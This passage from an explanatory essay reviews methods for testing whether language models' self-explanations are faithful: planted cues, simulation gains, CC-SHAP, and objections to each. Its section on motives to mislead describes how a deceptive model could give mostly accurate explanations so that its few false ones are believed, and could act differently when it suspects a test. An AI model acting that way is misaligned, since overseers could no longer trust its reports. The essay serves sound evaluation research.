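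The instruction made both models look less faithful on the planted-cue test but more faithful on the other two. This is probably because the instruction usually stopped the hint from working, and the cue test leaves out those successes, counting only the cases where the hint still changed the answer. The wrapper's score of 100 per cent is guaranteed, because the wrapper deletes every hint that the explanation doesn't mention, so an unmentioned hint can't affect the final answer. The wrapper's NSG is more informative but imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 47 per cent for Qwen.

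The tests also gave conflicting results on questions designed to reveal social bias. For the unmodified Qwen 3.5 9B, the concept-edit correlation was 0.78, so the explanations mostly credited the facts that mattered, but the NSG was only 0.6 per cent. Knowing that a fact mattered doesn't necessarily reveal which answer it favoured, and the simulator's predictions may have reflected its importance even without the explanation.

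### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) that tests like these measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they only compare a model's outputs with its other outputs. For example, the lender's model with the memorised table can always act as its explanation implies without working in the way the explanation describes.

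The objection that a test measures only self-consistency also applies to simulation tests, but self-consistency can still be informative. If a model's explanation is that postcodes don't matter, and its decisions stay the same whenever an experimenter changes the postcode, then its decisions don't depend on postcodes within the range tested, and for many purposes that is what people want to know.

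Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and scores the match from −1 to 1. It needs no edited inputs, and it can detect when a model produces its answers and explanations in different ways even though they look consistent. In one set of results for chains of thought, the average scores were all between −0.11 and 0.18, so the match was weak. But Parcalabescu and Frank describe CC-SHAP, too, as a measure of self-consistency. Even if the same words contribute to both the answer and the explanation, the explanation could still misdescribe how the model used them.

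### Do planted cues still work on newer models?

Mayne and colleagues argue that cue tests have a "vanishing signal problem", because they only work when a model falls for the cue, and better models do so less often. Anthropic stopped using the method for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and wrote in that model's 2025 system card (a report on its abilities and risks) that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Simulation tests don't depend on such mistakes, because even a perfect model should change its answer when a relevant fact changes.

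Cues influence models' answers less than they used to, but they still have some effect. Hase and Potts's cues changed 16 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's answers to exam questions, and hints changed some answers from Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a wrong option on 24 per cent of questions when it was marked with a black square that had marked the right option in ten earlier examples. Later Claude models, including Fable 5, also follow some incorrect hints.

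The main drawback of a weaker cue is a smaller sample. If a cue changes 16 per cent of the answers to 2,000 questions, researchers have 320 explanations to check, and a measured disclosure rate of 50 per cent has a standard error of 2.8 points. If it changes 1 per cent, they have 20 explanations and a standard error of 11 points. Researchers can enlarge the sample again by using harder questions or more persuasive cues. Simulation tests have a similar problem, because the gain from an explanation tends to shrink as simulators get better at predicting without one.

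A more serious weakness is how researchers score the explanations. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, argues that the result depends on which classifier they use to check whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint. A single figure such as DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent therefore isn't an objective property of the model.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found that reasoning that failed the cue test often passed other tests, more than half the time in some models. Giving models more room to write also made them mention hints much more often, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. A language model makes many calculations in parallel, and any short account of them has to leave some out. The paper therefore argues that an explanation that fails to mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

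This is a reasonable defence of an explanation that omits a minor influence. It is less convincing when the hint reversed the answer, because the reader is then missing the deciding fact. The two omissions score differently on a simulation test, because leaving out a minor influence causes the reader to make few wrong predictions.

### Objections to testing self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues call self-explanations "questionably faithful" and consider existing tests unsuitable for them. They argue that a language model has no access to the process that produces its outputs, so its self-explanations are unlikely to result from real introspection. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision. These are good reasons for suspicion, but a simulation test doesn't depend on introspection and can test a statement about the model regardless of where the statement came from. Researchers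 can check whether the request changed the decision by comparing the model's answers with those it gives without being asked for an explanation.

Their other objections concern Jacovi and Goldberg's assumptions. A model can give different answers to the same question, which makes it hard to compare reasoning processes by comparing outputs. Repeated sampling can deal with this, and Mayne and colleagues used it to estimate how much of the unfaithfulness they measured was due to randomness.

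Trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can also change a language model's answer, so an unexpected change after an edit may have nothing to do with the edited fact. Experimenters can estimate how often this happens by making trivial edits as well as meaningful ones and comparing how often the answer changes. If it changes equally often in both cases, the experiment isn't informative about the explanation.

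Finally, tests that delete parts of the input can mislead. A model may still call a review positive after an experimenter removes every positive word, or it may refuse to answer because the text no longer makes sense. Artificial inputs can also contain patterns that a model exploits. These problems are serious for tests that mask words, but less serious for tests that replace one plausible patient with another from the same records.

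Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. They prefer to judge explanations by whether people can act on them, but they add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. A rejected loan applicant, for example, needs a faithful explanation to act on safely.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against inferring that an explanation is faithful because it is useful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

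### Rare cases and motives to mislead

NSG is an average, and Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that it may not provide enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. Suppose a lender's model decides by income, except that it rejects anyone who has sued the lender, who make up one applicant in a thousand. The explanation "I decide by income" would correctly predict at least 99.9 per cent of decisions. A test with 7,000 cases would include about seven such applicants, who could change the accuracy by at most 0.1 points. That difference would be too small to notice, since the confidence intervals for the gains in Mayne and colleagues' study extend about 0.8 points either way.

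Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring faithfulness separately for different regions of the input space. This would help a bank only if it already suspected a problem with litigants, in which case it could test a few hundred of them.

A model with a motive to misreport is harder to test. Mayne and colleagues studied settings in which the models had no clear incentive to hide their reasons, and they say it is unknown how faithfulness in those settings relates to faithfulness in a model that is trying to deceive. A deceptive model would have good reason to explain most of its decisions accurately, because people would then be more likely to believe its few false explanations. It might also behave differently if it recognised the test. Mayne and colleagues saw signs, though rarely, that models knew they were being evaluated.

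Tests based on real conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but some motives are still difficult to test by editing a prompt. *Would this change your answer?* gives the example of a model that may have behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so. Checking this would require an edit that removes the suspicion and changes nothing else, and there may be no such edit.

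In such cases, developers can use other methods. For the 2026 Claude Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for thoughts that didn't appear in the model's output, including suspicions of being tested and reasoning about how it would be graded. *Would this change your answer?* notes that Anthropic hedged most of these examples because it had nothing to check them against.

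### Faithful in what sense?

*Would this change your answer?* defines an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, and explicitly not as an account of the model's internal computation. Predictive information can support faithfulness in this behavioural sense. If the explanation "I decide by income" still predicts the decisions of a bank's lending model after an experimenter has separated income from postcode and other likely alternatives, the bank can reasonably conclude that the decisions depend on income for applicants like those in the test. Without that separation, it can conclude only that income predicts the decisions, which could be true even if income doesn't influence them.

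Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness demands more than accurate prediction, since it requires an explanation to represent the model's actual reasoning process. Testing predictions can make some accounts of that process less likely, because a wrong account will often predict the wrong behaviour in some cases. But it can't distinguish between accounts that predict the same behaviour. For that, researchers need evidence from inside the model, such as whether changing its activations changes the decision as the explanation implies.
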